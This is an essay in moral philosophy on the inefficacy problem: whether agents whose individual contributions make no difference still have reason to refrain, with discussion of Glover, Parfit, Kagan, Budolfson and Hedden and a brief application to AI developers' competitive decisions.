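# Reasons for restraint when one agent's effect on the total harm is negligible

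## The no-difference argument and the four situations in which it arises

Many serious harms are caused by large numbers of people who each contribute little. Drivers together pollute a city's air, and shoppers together sustain a trade that mistreats its workers. Any one of them can say that the harm would be just as great without their contribution. Moral philosophers disagree about whether this reply, when it is true, removes every reason for restraint. They call this the inefficacy problem, the problem of collective harm or the problem of collective impact, and much of the debate goes back to a 1975 essay by the British philosopher Jonathan Glover.

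Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the essay's Polish translation, describes a village where a hundred unarmed people are eating lunch. A hundred hungry bandits arrive with guns, and each takes one villager's meal. Each bandit has clearly harmed one person. A week later they plan to do the same again, but some have moral doubts, and one bandit finds a way to ease them. Every bowl holds a hundred beans, so the bandits tie up the villagers and each takes a single bean from every bowl. In Glover's English wording, which Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes, the pleasure of one baked bean is "below the discrimination threshold", meaning that nobody can tell a lunch with that bean from a lunch without it. The bandits go home "pleased to have done no harm". Yet on both days they take all ten thousand beans, every villager goes without lunch and every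 bandit eats a hundred beans.

The men in Glover's example tie people up at gunpoint, which is wrong whatever happens to the beans, so a reader's certainty that the second raid is wrong may come partly from that. The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, who based several of his own cases on Glover's, had the same problem with an example about torturers. *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988) replaces the torturers with drivers in a city like Los Angeles, many of whom fail to repair the purifiers on their exhausts. Residents suffer badly from the polluted air, but no single driver makes a perceptible difference to any of them.

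### The premises and who denies them

The bandits and the drivers have the same excuse. In steps, the no-difference argument runs:

1. Together, these acts cause great harm.
2. My act makes no difference to that harm, which would be as great if I refrained.
3. Only a difference to the harm could give me a reason to refrain.
4. So I have no reason to refrain.

The conclusion follows only if "difference" means the same thing throughout. If nobody could notice the loss of one bean, the bandit who takes it makes no noticeable difference, but he still needs to show that only noticeable differences count. A voter's ballot will almost certainly change nothing, but there is a small chance that it will, and she needs to explain why that chance gives her no reason. Much of the dispute is about whether any single meaning makes premises 2 and 3 both true. Premise 1 is seldom disputed because it is part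 of the description of the cases.

Some philosophers reject premise 2 by appealing to the chance that a single act will set off the harm. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that even a small chance can make an act's expected results bad enough for the act to be wrong. Budolfson (2018) disputes this in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*. Others reject the premise because they think tiny harms still count as harms. Parfit believed that a pain can get worse by less than the sufferer can notice. Glover held that when a hundred acts together make a noticeable difference, each agent has caused a hundredth of it. On this view, a bandit in the second raid has caused a hundredth of the loss of a hundred lunches, which is one lunch, the same amount he took the week before.

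Anyone who grants that the act changes nothing but still finds a reason against it rejects premise 3. The philosopher Julia Nefsky argues that an act can help to bring about an outcome, and so have a point, without making the difference between one outcome and another. Other writers appeal to complicity in what the group does, fairness towards the people who do hold back, the agent's own integrity, or the rules that everyone would do best to follow. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) divides all these replies into instrumental ones, on which the single act could have some influence on the outcome, and non-instrumental ones, on which the reason lies elsewhere. Her division does not match the premises neatly, because her own reply is instrumental but does not deny premise 2. She doubts that non-instrumental replies are enough on their own.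 If someone asks why she should give up a pint of water that will relieve nobody's thirst, it is odd to answer that she would be doing her part in relieving it.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong accepts something close to the conclusion for people who drive gas-guzzling cars for fun on Sunday afternoons. He argues that no one driver emits enough to cause harm, so no driver is obliged to stop, although they should all press their governments to outlaw the pastime. Hindriks, in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, calls this the minimal solution and contrasts it with the maximal one, on which almost everybody who can contribute to a better outcome ought to do so. He thinks the maximal solution appeals from the point of view of a victim, who will ask how it could be wrong for one person to treat people this way but not wrong for many people to do it in combination. The minimal solution appeals from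 the point of view of a contributor, who will ask how an act that is innocent when he alone does it could become wrong because others do it too. Both questions are fair, and a solution that answers only one of them seems incomplete.

### Reasons, rightness and effects

Sinnott-Armstrong's claim is about obligation, but the no-difference argument has a stronger conclusion. A pro tanto reason counts for or against an act but can be outweighed. An all-things-considered duty is what an agent must do once all such reasons are weighed. Glover describes a scientist who could take a post in chemical weapons research and who has little standing among his colleagues, a large family to feed and hardly any prospect of other work. He might have a pro tanto reason to refuse and still, on balance, do no wrong by accepting. If the no-difference argument is sound, the weapons give him not even a pro tanto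 reason to refuse.

Any reason for restraint is therefore enough to defeat the argument, but finding one may settle little. *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh 2023) reports an estimate by the philosopher John Broome that a drive in an SUV does expected harm worth one dollar. That is a reason against driving, but a modest errand would outweigh it.

The difficulty is sharpest for act consequentialism, the view that an act is right if no available alternative has better consequences, or better expected consequences. An act consequentialist can hardly give up premise 3, which is nearly a restatement of the theory. As Kagan puts it, "consequentialism condemns my act only when my act makes a difference". He finds this embarrassing because the theory judges acts by their results, and people want to condemn these acts because of their results. The tension also arises outside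 moral theory. Venkatesh observes that most people believe both that they ought to join in collective efforts to make things better and that what an act would change matters a great deal to whether they ought to do it.

Act consequentialism can be stated in terms of consequences or expected consequences, and these two versions correspond to two senses of "right". In Parfit's terms, an act is objectively right if it is what the agent ought to do given all the morally relevant facts, and subjectively right if it is what the agent ought to do given what he has reason to believe at the time. If I give you a treatment that I have every reason to think will save your life, and it kills you, my act is subjectively right but objectively wrong.

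Parfit gives a case against the view that a sensible person should do whatever is most likely to be objectively right. Floodwater is rising on ten miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, with equal probability. The rescuers have to close one of three floodgates before they can find out which shaft the miners are in.

| | Saved if the men are in shaft A | Saved if the men are in shaft B | Expected number saved |
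|---|---|---|---|
| Close gate 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Close gate 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Close gate 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The rescuers ought to close gate 3, even though they know this is objectively wrong, since with full knowledge they would close one of the other gates and save a tenth man. Anyone deciding what to do has to aim at subjective rightness. An act consequentialist measures this by the act's expected effect, shown in the last column of the table, which is the sum of its possible effects, each multiplied by its probability. Parfit gives the example of an act with a 1/2 chance of saving twenty lives and a 1/5 chance of causing five deaths. Its expected effect is 10 − 1 = 9 lives saved.

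After a candidate has won by nine thousand votes, a citizen who stayed home can use the no-difference argument and say truly that her ballot would have changed nothing. But she did not know this on the morning of the election, and what she had reason to do depended on the chances as she could judge them then.

Marginal effects should also be distinguished from average effects. The marginal effect of an act is the difference between the outcome with it and the outcome without it, given what everyone else does. The average effect is the total effect of all the acts divided by their number. In the second raid the two are equal, because each bandit removes a hundred beans. They differ in an example that Glover takes from the philosopher David Lyons, in which eight men push a car up a hill but six would be enough. On average each contributes an eighth of the ascent, but any one of them could walk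 away and the car would still reach the top, so each man's marginal effect on whether it gets there is zero. Whether an act "makes no difference" also depends on which outcome is being considered, since, as Glover points out, a man who walks away does affect how hard the others have to push.

### Four situations

People who claim that their actions make no difference are often mistaken, and it helps to set such cases aside. A person may decline to give to charity because poverty will continue whatever she does. That is true, but her money may still get one poor child an education, which is a large effect on that child. Glover calls this mistake an illusion of context. A sizeable benefit looks like nothing beside such a vast problem, although it would seem important anywhere else.

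The cases that survive this test are of four kinds.

| Situation | Example | What happens if this agent refrains |
|---|---|---|
| A small chance of a large effect | One vote in a general election | Almost certainly nothing changes, but a single vote could decide the result |
| A certain but tiny effect on many people | One heater left on during a power shortage | Everyone's power cut is a hundredth of a second shorter |
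| An outcome already settled by others | Two gunmen fire at once, and either shot would kill | The victim dies from the other shot |
| Replacement by another agent | A chemist takes a job in weapons research | Another chemist takes the job and does the same work |

Voting and using a heater are easy to confuse because both involve one person among many, but Glover distinguishes them by the kind of threshold involved. An election has an absolute threshold, where one more vote turns defeat into victory, and an extra vote on either side of it changes nothing. Kagan calls this a triggering case, one in which harm rises only when the number of acts reaches some threshold. A single vote will most likely have no effect, but it might have a large one. Electricity use has no such threshold. Every heater lengthens the power cut a little, and the only threshold is the one below which people can't perceive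 the difference. This is an imperceptible difference case, like the second raid on the village. Using the heater certainly has an effect, and the question is whether one so small counts as harm.

Which row of the table a case belongs in can depend on what the agent knows. Glover imagines a voter who knows exactly how everybody else will vote. Unless the others are so evenly divided that her ballot would produce a tie or a one-vote win, she can be sure that it will not affect who wins. Her case then belongs with the gunmen, because others have settled the outcome and she has no chance of changing it. Philosophers call this overdetermination: enough others act to produce the outcome, so no single act is necessary for it.

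Other people can settle an outcome by doing too little as well as by doing too much, so even a substantial act can make no difference. In Hindriks's example, a patient will survive only if three nurses each give a different medicine. If two of them will not give theirs, the third nurse's dose will not save the patient, however potent the drug.

The chemist's position resembles the gunman's, and writers have often treated the two together, but the mechanism is different. If one gunman lowers his weapon, one fewer bullet is fired, but the victim still dies. If the chemist turns down the job, the number of chemists making weapons stays the same because his refusal brings in the other one. This is pre-emption, in which another agent does the same thing if the first agent refrains. The chemist's work may have enormous effects, so nobody can excuse it as negligible in itself. Venkatesh argues that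 an appeal to chances cannot help where replacement is certain.

A reply that works for one situation may therefore fail for another. Calculating the chance of making a difference helps with the uncertain voter, but not with the gunman if he is sure that the other man will fire. The view that imperceptible harms are real harms is relevant to the heater but doesn't help with the chemist, because nothing about his work is imperceptible.

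### The contrast with the prisoner's dilemma

Readers who know some game theory may think this is the prisoner's dilemma. In that puzzle, the police hold two suspects in separate cells, and each must decide whether to confess. If both stay silent, each serves two years. Confessing takes one year off a suspect's own sentence and adds five to the other's. Each therefore serves less time by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, each serves six years instead of two.

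Each confession here makes a large difference, adding four years to the total that the two men serve whether or not the other man confesses. An act consequentialist who counts both men's years equally therefore keeps silent. Parfit pictures outcomes as a landscape in which higher ground is better. A case like this one resembles Mount Fuji, where each person's route to the summit goes uphill all the way, so the group falls short only if its members individually do worse than they could. The case of the two gunmen resembles a flat valley, where neither man can reach higher ground by changing course alone, though the two of them could together.

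The prisoner's dilemma also depends on motives, since it would disappear if each prisoner cared as much about the other as about himself. The no-difference argument remains even when everyone is unselfish. Parfit (1984) imagined a crowd of altruists who can each add a pint of water to a cart bound for a great many thirsty, wounded men. Each altruist may still wonder what good one more drop per man would do.

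The two problems can occur together, as when each of many fishermen, for his own gain, imposes a trivial loss on each of the others. Making the fishermen unselfish would solve only one of the problems, because an unselfish fisherman could still doubt whether so trivial a loss is any reason to stop.

### Two decisions by AI developers

AI companies have an obvious use for the no-difference argument. Suppose a company's model has a risky capability, such as breaking into computer systems, and the company must decide whether to withhold it when competitors may soon release something similar. It could give the chemist's excuse that someone else will do it anyway, but it would have to guess whether a rival will, how soon and with what model, whereas philosophers can simply stipulate that another chemist will take the job. A company may also have to decide whether to pay for safety testing that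 its competitors skip, when it is unclear whether one developer's care can noticeably reduce a danger that all of them create. Because only the careful company bears the expense, this second decision may also be partly a prisoner's dilemma.

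## How much of a joint effect counts as one agent's own

When average and marginal effects are equal, as in the case of the bandits and the beans, we can easily say how much of the loss each man caused. This is harder when eight men push a car up a hill and six would have been enough. We could credit each man with an equal share of the ascent or with his marginal effect, which is zero. We could also start from the group and say that each man's push counts because it is one of the eight that together got the car to the top.

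These ways of counting challenge different premises of the no-difference argument. If every participant owns an equal share of the harm, then each owns some of it, and the second premise is false. If an act can be wrong because of the group of acts it belongs to, the second premise may be true, but the third is false, because an agent can have a reason to refrain that doesn't depend on making a difference to the harm.

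### Equal shares and the rescue mission

The share-of-the-total view divides credit for a joint effect equally among the participants. Carter, in *Dilemmas*, gives the example of two friends who save a hundred lives together. It seems obvious that each should get credit for fifty, and just as obvious that each should always act to save as many lives as possible. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, devised a case in which acting on the share-of-the-total view means that fewer lives are saved.

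A hundred miners will die unless four people work together to save them. Three have volunteered, and you could be the fourth. If you don't join, a fifth person will take your place and the miners will still live. Elsewhere, ten other people will die unless you go and save them, which you can do alone. The marginal effects in the table compare each option with your doing nothing.

| | Miners saved | Others saved | Your equal share | Your marginal effect |
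|---|---|---|---|---|
| You join the rescue | 100 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| You go elsewhere | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

On the share-of-the-total view, you should join the miners' rescue, because your share would be 25 lives and you could save only 10 otherwise. But the miners would have survived without you, so if you join, the ten people you could have saved die and no one else is saved in their place.

The equal-shares view can also lead a rescuer to leave a group that needs her. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* argues against the view using Parfit's second rescue mission. A hundred people will again die unless you and three others save them, but now nobody can take your place. You could instead save fifty people on your own. Your share of the joint rescue is still 25 people, so the view implies that you should save the fifty, even though the hundred will then die.

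A defender of equal shares could fix the first result by subtracting whatever your joining takes from someone else's share. If you stay away, the fifth person gets credit for 25 miners. Your joining therefore adds 25 to your share and removes 25 from his, for a net change of zero. But making this correction in every case means calculating how an act changes the sum of all the shares. Because the shares always sum to the total, this is the change in the total, and the corrected view becomes the view that marginal effects are what count.

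Equal shares are appealing partly because they add up to the total, as marginal effects often do not. The same blog post describes a debater who wins because two of three judges vote for him. He would have lost if either of those judges had voted against him, or without his own performance, so three people each made the whole difference to a single victory. In the second rescue mission, each of the four rescuers has a marginal effect of a hundred lives, which adds up to four hundred, although only a hundred people were in danger. This would be a serious fault if the figures were meant to divide up a total, but a rescuer who is deciding where to go compares the outcomes of her own options and never has to add her figure to anyone else's.

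Courts sometimes need to divide liability into shares that add up to the whole. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, describes a Michigan case about the drug diethylstilbestrol. Nobody could establish which manufacturer's product had injured which victim, so the court divided the liability according to each company's share of the state market. Somebody has to pay a fixed sum of compensation, and market share is a sensible way to split it. Parfit denied that blame can be divided this way, since two murderers who shoot the same man do not each deserve half the blame that a single murderer would.

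### The second mistake

The share-of-the-total view comes first in Parfit's list of five mistakes in moral mathematics:

1. Crediting each member of a group with an equal share of what the group brings about.
2. Assuming that, if an act is right or wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that particular act are relevant.
3. Ignoring small chances, even when a great deal is at stake.
4. Ignoring very small effects on very large numbers of people.
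5. Ignoring imperceptible effects on very large numbers of people.

Parfit rejected equal shares, but the second item shows that in 1984 he also thought marginal effects insufficient. His main reason was the case of the two gunmen. Neither makes things worse for the victim, given what the other does, but together they kill him.

Parfit's solution, which Petersson (2004) quotes and examines in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is Not About the Worth of Mere Participation*, was a principle about groups. It holds that an act can be wrong even though it harms nobody, if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Likewise, a person may be obliged to do something that benefits nobody, if it belongs to a set of acts that together do good. Parfit defined the relevant group as the smallest one such that, if all its members had acted differently, the other people would not have been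 harmed.

The word "smallest" excludes people who had nothing to do with the harm. Suppose a bystander was whistling while the two gunmen fired. The victim would have lived if all three had acted differently, but also if only the gunmen had, so the whistler is not part of the smallest group.

People whose contributions are superfluous are harder to deal with. If *n* people act and *k* of them would have been enough to cause the harm, then *n* − *k* + 1 of them would have had to act differently to prevent it. Tomlin (2022), in *The Impure Non-Identity Problem*, gives a version of the gunmen's case in which five people stab Julius Caesar and one stab is enough to kill him. The table adds two cases in which ten factories each release waste into a lake. In the first, the fish die only if all ten do so, and in the second, six are enough.

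| Case | People or firms that act | Number enough for the harm | Smallest group that could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two gunmen | 2 | 1 | 2 (both men) |
| Five stabbers | 5 | 1 | 5 (all of them) |
| Ten factories, all necessary | 10 | 10 | 1 (any one factory) |
| Ten factories, six enough | 10 | 6 | 5 (any five factories) |

The definition gives the clear answer most people would expect for the gunmen and the stabbers, but not for the factories in the last row. Any five of the ten factories could have saved the fish by stopping, and there are 252 such groups of five. Either every factory counts, because each belongs to some group of the right size, or no factory can be shown to belong to *the* group that killed the fish. The same problem arises with rescues. If five people turn up when four would be enough, the smallest group whose absence would have doomed the miners is any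 two of them. The unnecessary fifth rescuer, like each of the others, belongs to four of the ten possible pairs, so the definition does not identify her as unnecessary.

Parfit's smallest-group test does better when one person acts only because of what another has done. In a case of Parfit's that Petersson discusses, X tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save somebody else's life, but only in a way that will kill the poisoned man at once and painlessly. Y goes ahead because the man is about to die anyway. Although Y's act kills the man, the smallest group that could have prevented his death by acting differently has one member, X. If X had not poisoned him, Y would not have acted, and the man would have lived. Parfit concludes that Y acts rightly.

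### Why Parfit gave up the appeal to groups

For a time Parfit relied on groups even more heavily. In a 1986 reply to critics, he used them to explain how acts with imperceptible effects can be wrong. Two years later, in the unfinished draft of *What We Together Do*, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that moral theory never needs to appeal to the effects of what people do together.

He had once thought that some cases could not be explained in any other way, among them coordination problems, in which what each person should do depends on what the others do. In *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, Woodard uses the example of High-Low, a game in which two players each choose High or Low. They get 10 if both choose High, 6 if both choose Low and nothing if their choices differ. If both choose Low, neither could have done better by changing only his own choice, because they would then have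 got nothing. Yet High is obviously the right choice, and Woodard argues that group-based reasons help to explain why.

Parfit's draft discusses a case of the same form, taken from the philosopher Donald Regan. He grants that two people who settle for the worse outcome have together done less well than they could, although each did the best he could given the other's choice. But he thinks that individuals can reach the better outcome by considering only the expected effects of their own acts. Each can predict that the other will aim for the best outcome, because it stands out. They don't need to be confident of this. In High-Low, if the other player chooses High with probability *p*, High is worth 10*p* and Low is worth 6(1 − *p*), so High is better whenever *p* is above 3/8.

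Aiming for the group's best outcome can even be a poor way to decide what to do. Parfit imagines two rescuers who cannot communicate and each have three options. They will save nine people if both choose A, ten if both choose B, ten if both choose C and nobody if their choices differ. Nothing distinguishes B from C, so rescuers who pick between them at random will match half the time and save five people on average. They should both choose A, which stands out as the only option that saves nine.

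People can also go wrong by acting on expected effects. If a credible joker persuades each High-Low player that the other will choose Low, both will choose Low and get 6. Parfit blames the joker. A rule that told people to ignore their beliefs about what others will do would avoid this loss, but he thinks it would lead to greater losses in other cases.

Parfit's revised verdict is that the two gunmen together acted wrongly in the objective sense, if the group can be judged at all, but that neither did so individually, much as people who are each weak may be strong together. Whether either man deserves blame depends instead on what he had reason to believe and what he was trying to do. Since a group makes no decision beyond those of its members, Parfit sees no need for a further practical principle about what the group should do.

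Parfit also thought that the appeal to groups could not stand on its own, for two reasons that he gave only briefly, in the outline of a section he had not yet written. One reason concerns who belongs to the group. Suppose that a hundred and one altruists each pour a pint of water into a cart for wounded men, but the cart holds only a hundred pints. The last pint makes another pint overflow. The last altruist acted just as the others did, but she is not in the group that helped the men, because her pint gave them no extra water. We therefore have to look at the effects of single acts to find out who is in the group, and Parfit thought that we might then as well appeal to those effects directly.

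His other reason is that equal shares can give the wrong weight to each member's reason to act. If we divide the hundred pints equally among a hundred and one people, the last altruist gets credit for about 0.99 of a pint, although she added nothing. Equal shares give the right weight only when the average and marginal effects are the same, as they are until the cart is full. When they differ, Parfit says, we should go by the marginal effect, which again is the effect of a single act.

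The argument about membership is more convincing for the cart than for the gunmen. Neither gunman's shot made a marginal difference, but both men clearly belong to the group that killed the victim, and the whistling bystander does not. Some feature of each shot other than its marginal effect must explain this.

Outside philosophy, uncertainty about who or what belongs to a set can help people escape responsibility. Shrader-Frechette notes that American nuclear tests exposed about 400,000 servicemen to fallout between 1951 and 1962. When veterans or their survivors later sought compensation, the government argued that the many other exposures needed for perceptible harm had not occurred. When she wrote, the courts had awarded benefits to only ten men.

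Parfit still saw one use for thinking about groups. A driver with an unrepaired exhaust purifier affects each resident of his city so little that he may feel no sympathy for any of them. It may help him to remember that he belongs to a group that makes life in the city worse and may even be killing people with weak lungs. Parfit called this a moral microscope, a name he took from the philosopher C. D. Broad. It corrects the driver's feelings without giving him a new reason. Parfit thought it even better to imagine all the small effects of one's act falling on a single person.

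### The defence of group effects

Parfit's draft owes much to Frank Jackson's *Group Morality* (1987), from which Parfit took the idea that two people together can have an alternative that neither has alone. This idea makes it reasonable to assess what groups do, but it leaves open whether a member of a group that acts wrongly has himself acted wrongly. In *Which Effects?* (1997), Jackson argued that consequentialists should reject Parfit's group principle. He thought the so-called second mistake, as Parfit worded it, was a truism, because if an act is wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that act can be relevant.

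As Petersson reports it, Jackson objects to condemning both gunmen because if one of them had held his fire, the other would have done all the killing. The victim would still have died, and only who killed him would have changed. Anyone who thinks this difference matters is giving agents a special concern with what they themselves do, whereas a consequentialist is supposed to value outcomes the same way whoever brings them about.

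The philosopher Ben Eggleston replied in 2000 that who does the killing might not affect how good an outcome is but still affect how well someone has behaved. In an example he takes from Jackson, I must either kill one of your parents or let you kill both. I behave better, by consequentialist standards, if I shoot one. Petersson is not persuaded, and he seems right. My shooting is better only because one person dies instead of two. Eggleston's stronger point is that Jackson begs the question by assuming that consequentialists must judge each act by its own contribution. Whether they may judge it by the effects of a set of acts is what Jackson and Parfit disagree about.

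Petersson is inclined to accept that point, but he asks what connects an act to the set. After the collapse of the cod stock off Newfoundland, any one fisherman might have said, perhaps truly, that the cod would have disappeared just as fast without him. If he still belongs to the set of people who destroyed the stock, it must be because his fishing tended to cause the collapse, not because he joined a union or knew the other crews. In the same way, each gunman started a process that would have killed the victim even if the other had not fired. Petersson counts this tendency among the effects of the act, although the act's marginal effect is zero. If he is right, the second mistake is not a truism, because an act has effects besides the difference it makes.

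On this account, belonging to the group is not what makes the act wrong. Petersson imagines someone who eats bad salmon and then has an unrelated brain haemorrhage, either of which would kill him at exactly the same moment. Both are bad for him in the way that the two shots are, but neither is participating in anything. His view therefore differs from accounts of complicity such as Christopher Kutz's, on which intentionally taking part can make a person answerable for what the group does.

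Petersson also doubts that the pair of shots harms the victim by Parfit's own test. Parfit held that an act harms someone if the person is worse off than he would have been without it. If the two shots had not both been fired, perhaps neither man would have fired, but perhaps one still would have, and the victim would have died anyway. Petersson thinks it arbitrary to assume that neither would have fired. Parfit could answer that his definition of the group stipulates that all its members act differently. But then groups and individuals harm people in different senses, and he would have to explain why the group sense matters morally.

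Petersson leaves open whether a mere tendency to cause harm matters morally. He claims only that people who want to condemn both gunmen are committed to thinking it does. A referee raised a case in which one gunman's shot is enough to kill the victim but also saves someone else's life. Petersson answers that the man is right to fire, but that his act still has a bad feature, and that he ought to save the life without creating a tendency to kill, if he can. A consequentialist who cares only about marginal effects will be indifferent between the two methods, since the victim dies either way.

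Eggleston has also accused Parfit of inconsistency. In the first rescue mission, Parfit faults equal shares for giving you a reason to join a group that does not need you. Yet he seems to admit reasons of this kind when he allows acts to be right or wrong because of the sets they belong to. Petersson replies that joining may have some value without being worth as much as saving 25 lives, so Parfit could consistently reject the larger figure and accept a smaller one. But the smaller figure would have to be less than the value of saving one life. Suppose that you could save only one person elsewhere instead of ten. If joining the unneeded rescue were worth more than saving that person, you should join, and that person would die for nothing. A value this small might still outweigh the loss of a free afternoon, but Petersson does not say how much weight joining should have.

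## Small chances of a large harm

Kagan answers the no-difference argument in triggering cases by appealing to the small chance that a single act will cross the threshold. In one of his examples, the people of a fishing village each take one fish too many from a small lake, and at some unknown point the stock collapses. Any one villager's extra fish probably makes no difference, but he can't be sure of that when he takes it.

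### The butcher's crate

Kagan applies the argument to a shopper deciding whether to buy a chicken. He assumes that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than its buyer enjoys eating it. If the butcher ordered a new bird after every sale, each purchase would do more harm than good, but butchers do not track sales that closely. Suppose chickens come in crates of 25 and the butcher orders another crate whenever he has sold 25. Then 24 purchases out of 25 have no effect on the farm, and the remaining one leads the farm to raise and slaughter 25 more chickens.

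A shopper who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1/25 chance of adding 25 chickens to the total, so the expected effect of her purchase is one chicken. The size of the crate drops out of the calculation. If every *T*-th purchase triggers an order for *T* more chickens, the expected effect of one purchase is

(1/*T*) × *T* = 1 chicken.

The shopper can know this without knowing *T*. Kagan thinks the two *T*s must roughly match, because a butcher who kept ordering fewer chickens than he sold would run out, and one who kept ordering more would be left with chickens that rot.

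Kagan points out that a purchase's marginal effect depends on how many chickens the butcher sells that day, not on whether it was the 25th. If he sells 67, he orders two crates, as he would have after selling 66. Even the person who bought the 50th chicken made no difference, since the next customer would have bought the 50th instead. If he sells exactly 150, he orders six crates, but he would have ordered only five if any one of the 150 customers had stayed away, so each of them has a marginal effect of 25 chickens. The chance that a shopper's purchase makes a difference is therefore the chance that the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. If she thinks every remainder is equally likely, that chance is again 1/25.

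The same result holds when crates vary in size. Suppose that *N* people could act, and that *H*(*k*) is the harm when *k* of them do. If *k* others act, my marginal effect is *H*(*k* + 1) − *H*(*k*). When we add up these differences for every *k* from 0 to *N* − 1, the middle terms cancel and leave *H*(*N*) − *H*(0), the total harm that *N* acts do. So if I think every number of other participants is equally likely, my expected effect is this total divided by *N*, which is the average effect. Allan Gibbard gave an argument of this kind in 1971, about people who cheat when the gas supply is under strain. He reasoned that if *n* cheats together bring calamity, then adding one more cheat must make things worse at some point.

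This reasoning requires the expected effect of an act to match its average effect. The two match only if the agent thinks she is about as likely to be at a threshold as at any given point between thresholds, though she need not think every total equally likely. They differ in a case Kagan describes, where a shopper is given proof that her butcher orders chickens in multiples of 25 and that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today. Her purchase would be the 67th, which does not reach a threshold, so its expected harm is zero. Kagan accepts that a consequentialist then has no objection to it, leaving aside any influence on other shoppers. He thinks such cases are rare because shoppers ordinarily don't have this information.

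### The T-shirt seller

Budolfson criticizes a calculation by the philosopher Alastair Norcross, who supposes that the American poultry industry would respond only if 10,000 people gave up chicken and that each of them had been eating 25 chickens a year. Someone who gives up chicken then has a 1/10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 birds a year, for an expected effect of 25 birds, the number she used to eat. Budolfson objects that the 1/10,000 chance does not follow from the thresholds being 10,000 people apart. It would be a reasonable estimate for someone who knew nothing else, but people usually know something about how far away the next threshold is.

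Budolfson's example is Richard, who prints cheap paper T-shirts in his basement and sells them online. For many years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month. He prints 20,000 at the start of every month and sells the leftovers to a neighbour, who burns them in a stove. If he ever sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 for the next one. Crossing that threshold would therefore add 5,000 shirts. If a customer's chance of crossing it were 1/5,000, Kagan's reasoning would give an expected effect of one shirt. Budolfson says the true figure is "essentially zero".

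He doesn't calculate it, but we can. A customer's purchase triggers the larger print run only if exactly 18,000 other people buy shirts that month. Suppose her beliefs about the number of other buyers follow a normal distribution with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500. She then expects the number to fall between 14,000 and 16,000 in about 95% of months, which is a generous spread, since sales have never left that range. The threshold is six standard deviations above the mean. The table shows how the result changes with her beliefs.

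| Beliefs about the number of other buyers | Chance that it is exactly 18,000 | Expected number of extra shirts |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread over 5,000 totals that include 18,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 |
| Normal, standard deviation 500 | About 1 in 80 billion | 0.00000006 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1,000 | About 1 in 226,000 | 0.02 |
| 99% normal with standard deviation 500, 1% anywhere from 0 to 50,000 | About 1 in 5 million | 0.001 |

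If demand follows the narrow normal distribution, a customer's expected effect is far below a millionth of a shirt. But she should not be so sure that next month will resemble the past, because a celebrity might wear one of the shirts or the website might fail. If she gives 1% credence to demand being anywhere from 0 to 50,000, the expected effect rises to about a thousandth of a shirt, more than sixteen thousand times as much. Almost all of this effect comes from the small chance that she is wrong about Richard's market.

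Budolfson is still right about Richard, because a thousandth of a shirt is far less than one shirt. Whether so small an effect matters depends on what is at stake. Hedden points out in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that buying a chicken can be wrong even if the expected effect is less than a whole chicken. If a chicken's suffering outweighs the extra pleasure of eating 100 chickens, an expected effect of one hundredth of a chicken is enough to make the purchase wrong. An expected effect of a thousandth would be enough only if the suffering outweighed the extra pleasure of eating 1,000 chickens.

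### Buffers in real markets

Budolfson thinks that real supply chains resemble Richard's business. Supermarkets and wholesalers regularly have meat left over, which they sell for dog food or animal feed. This slack acts as a buffer between the shopper and the farm. Budolfson thinks its reliability matters more than its size. If we can be sure that there is some slack at every stage, the chance that one purchase will affect the number of animals on the farm quickly becomes minute.

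He also argues that, when a purchase does have an effect, the effect may be smaller than Kagan's reasoning requires. Suppose that buying some beef raises the price of cattle by one cent. Ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford to feed, or as many as their grazing permits allow, and take whatever price they get. When conditions worsen, some feed their animals less before they reduce their herds. So a longer interval between thresholds need not mean a larger effect when a purchase crosses one.

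Budolfson applies Norcross's argument to electricity to argue that it proves too much. The argument implies that switching off the lights at home has an expected effect on power production close to the average effect. Budolfson thinks this is absurd, because the change is too small for the producers to measure. This example is less persuasive than the T-shirt example. A power grid has no stock of unsold electricity, so some generator has to supply whatever a household draws. Switching off the lights can therefore change production even if no one at the power station can detect the difference.

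Another of his points would matter even if he were wrong about actual markets. If factory farmers deliberately raised more animals than they could sell, so that no customer's purchase could affect the number raised, they would be behaving worse than they do now, and by doing so would have removed the act consequentialist's objection to buying from them. Anyone who finds this absurd needs a reason against buying that doesn't depend on the chance of making a difference.

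Hedden replies that buffers move the thresholds but don't remove them. If a wholesaler can sell surplus meat for dog food, demand may have to fall further before he orders less from the farms, but some fall would be large enough. Kagan had already granted that thresholds might be rare. Every probability counts toward expected value, however small, so the expected harm depends on whether the possible effect grows as its probability shrinks, which Hedden thinks it generally does.

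Hedden replies that Budolfson's example of the ranchers considers only the short run. A small fall in the price of beef may leave next year's herds unchanged, but lower profits leave ranchers with less to invest, discourage newcomers and lead some ranchers to raise sheep for wool instead. A single purchase is very unlikely to cause any one of these effects, but they could be large. Hedden acknowledges that considering the long run raises a different problem, which philosophers call cluelessness, because the distant effects of almost any act are very hard to foresee.

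Hedden concedes that, because expected value depends on the agent's evidence, no a priori argument can show that the expected effect of a purchase always matches the average effect. An evil demon could give everyone misleading evidence that they were nowhere near a threshold, and then their acts would not be wrong on expected-value grounds. The more someone learns about the thresholds and about other people's behaviour, the smaller her expected effect will usually become, except in the rare case where she learns that she is right at a threshold. Budolfson stipulates all of these facts in his T-shirt example, but Hedden says that real shoppers know very little about how many chickens the world eats or where the buffers leave the thresholds, and that even industry experts could not say roughly where the long-run thresholds are.

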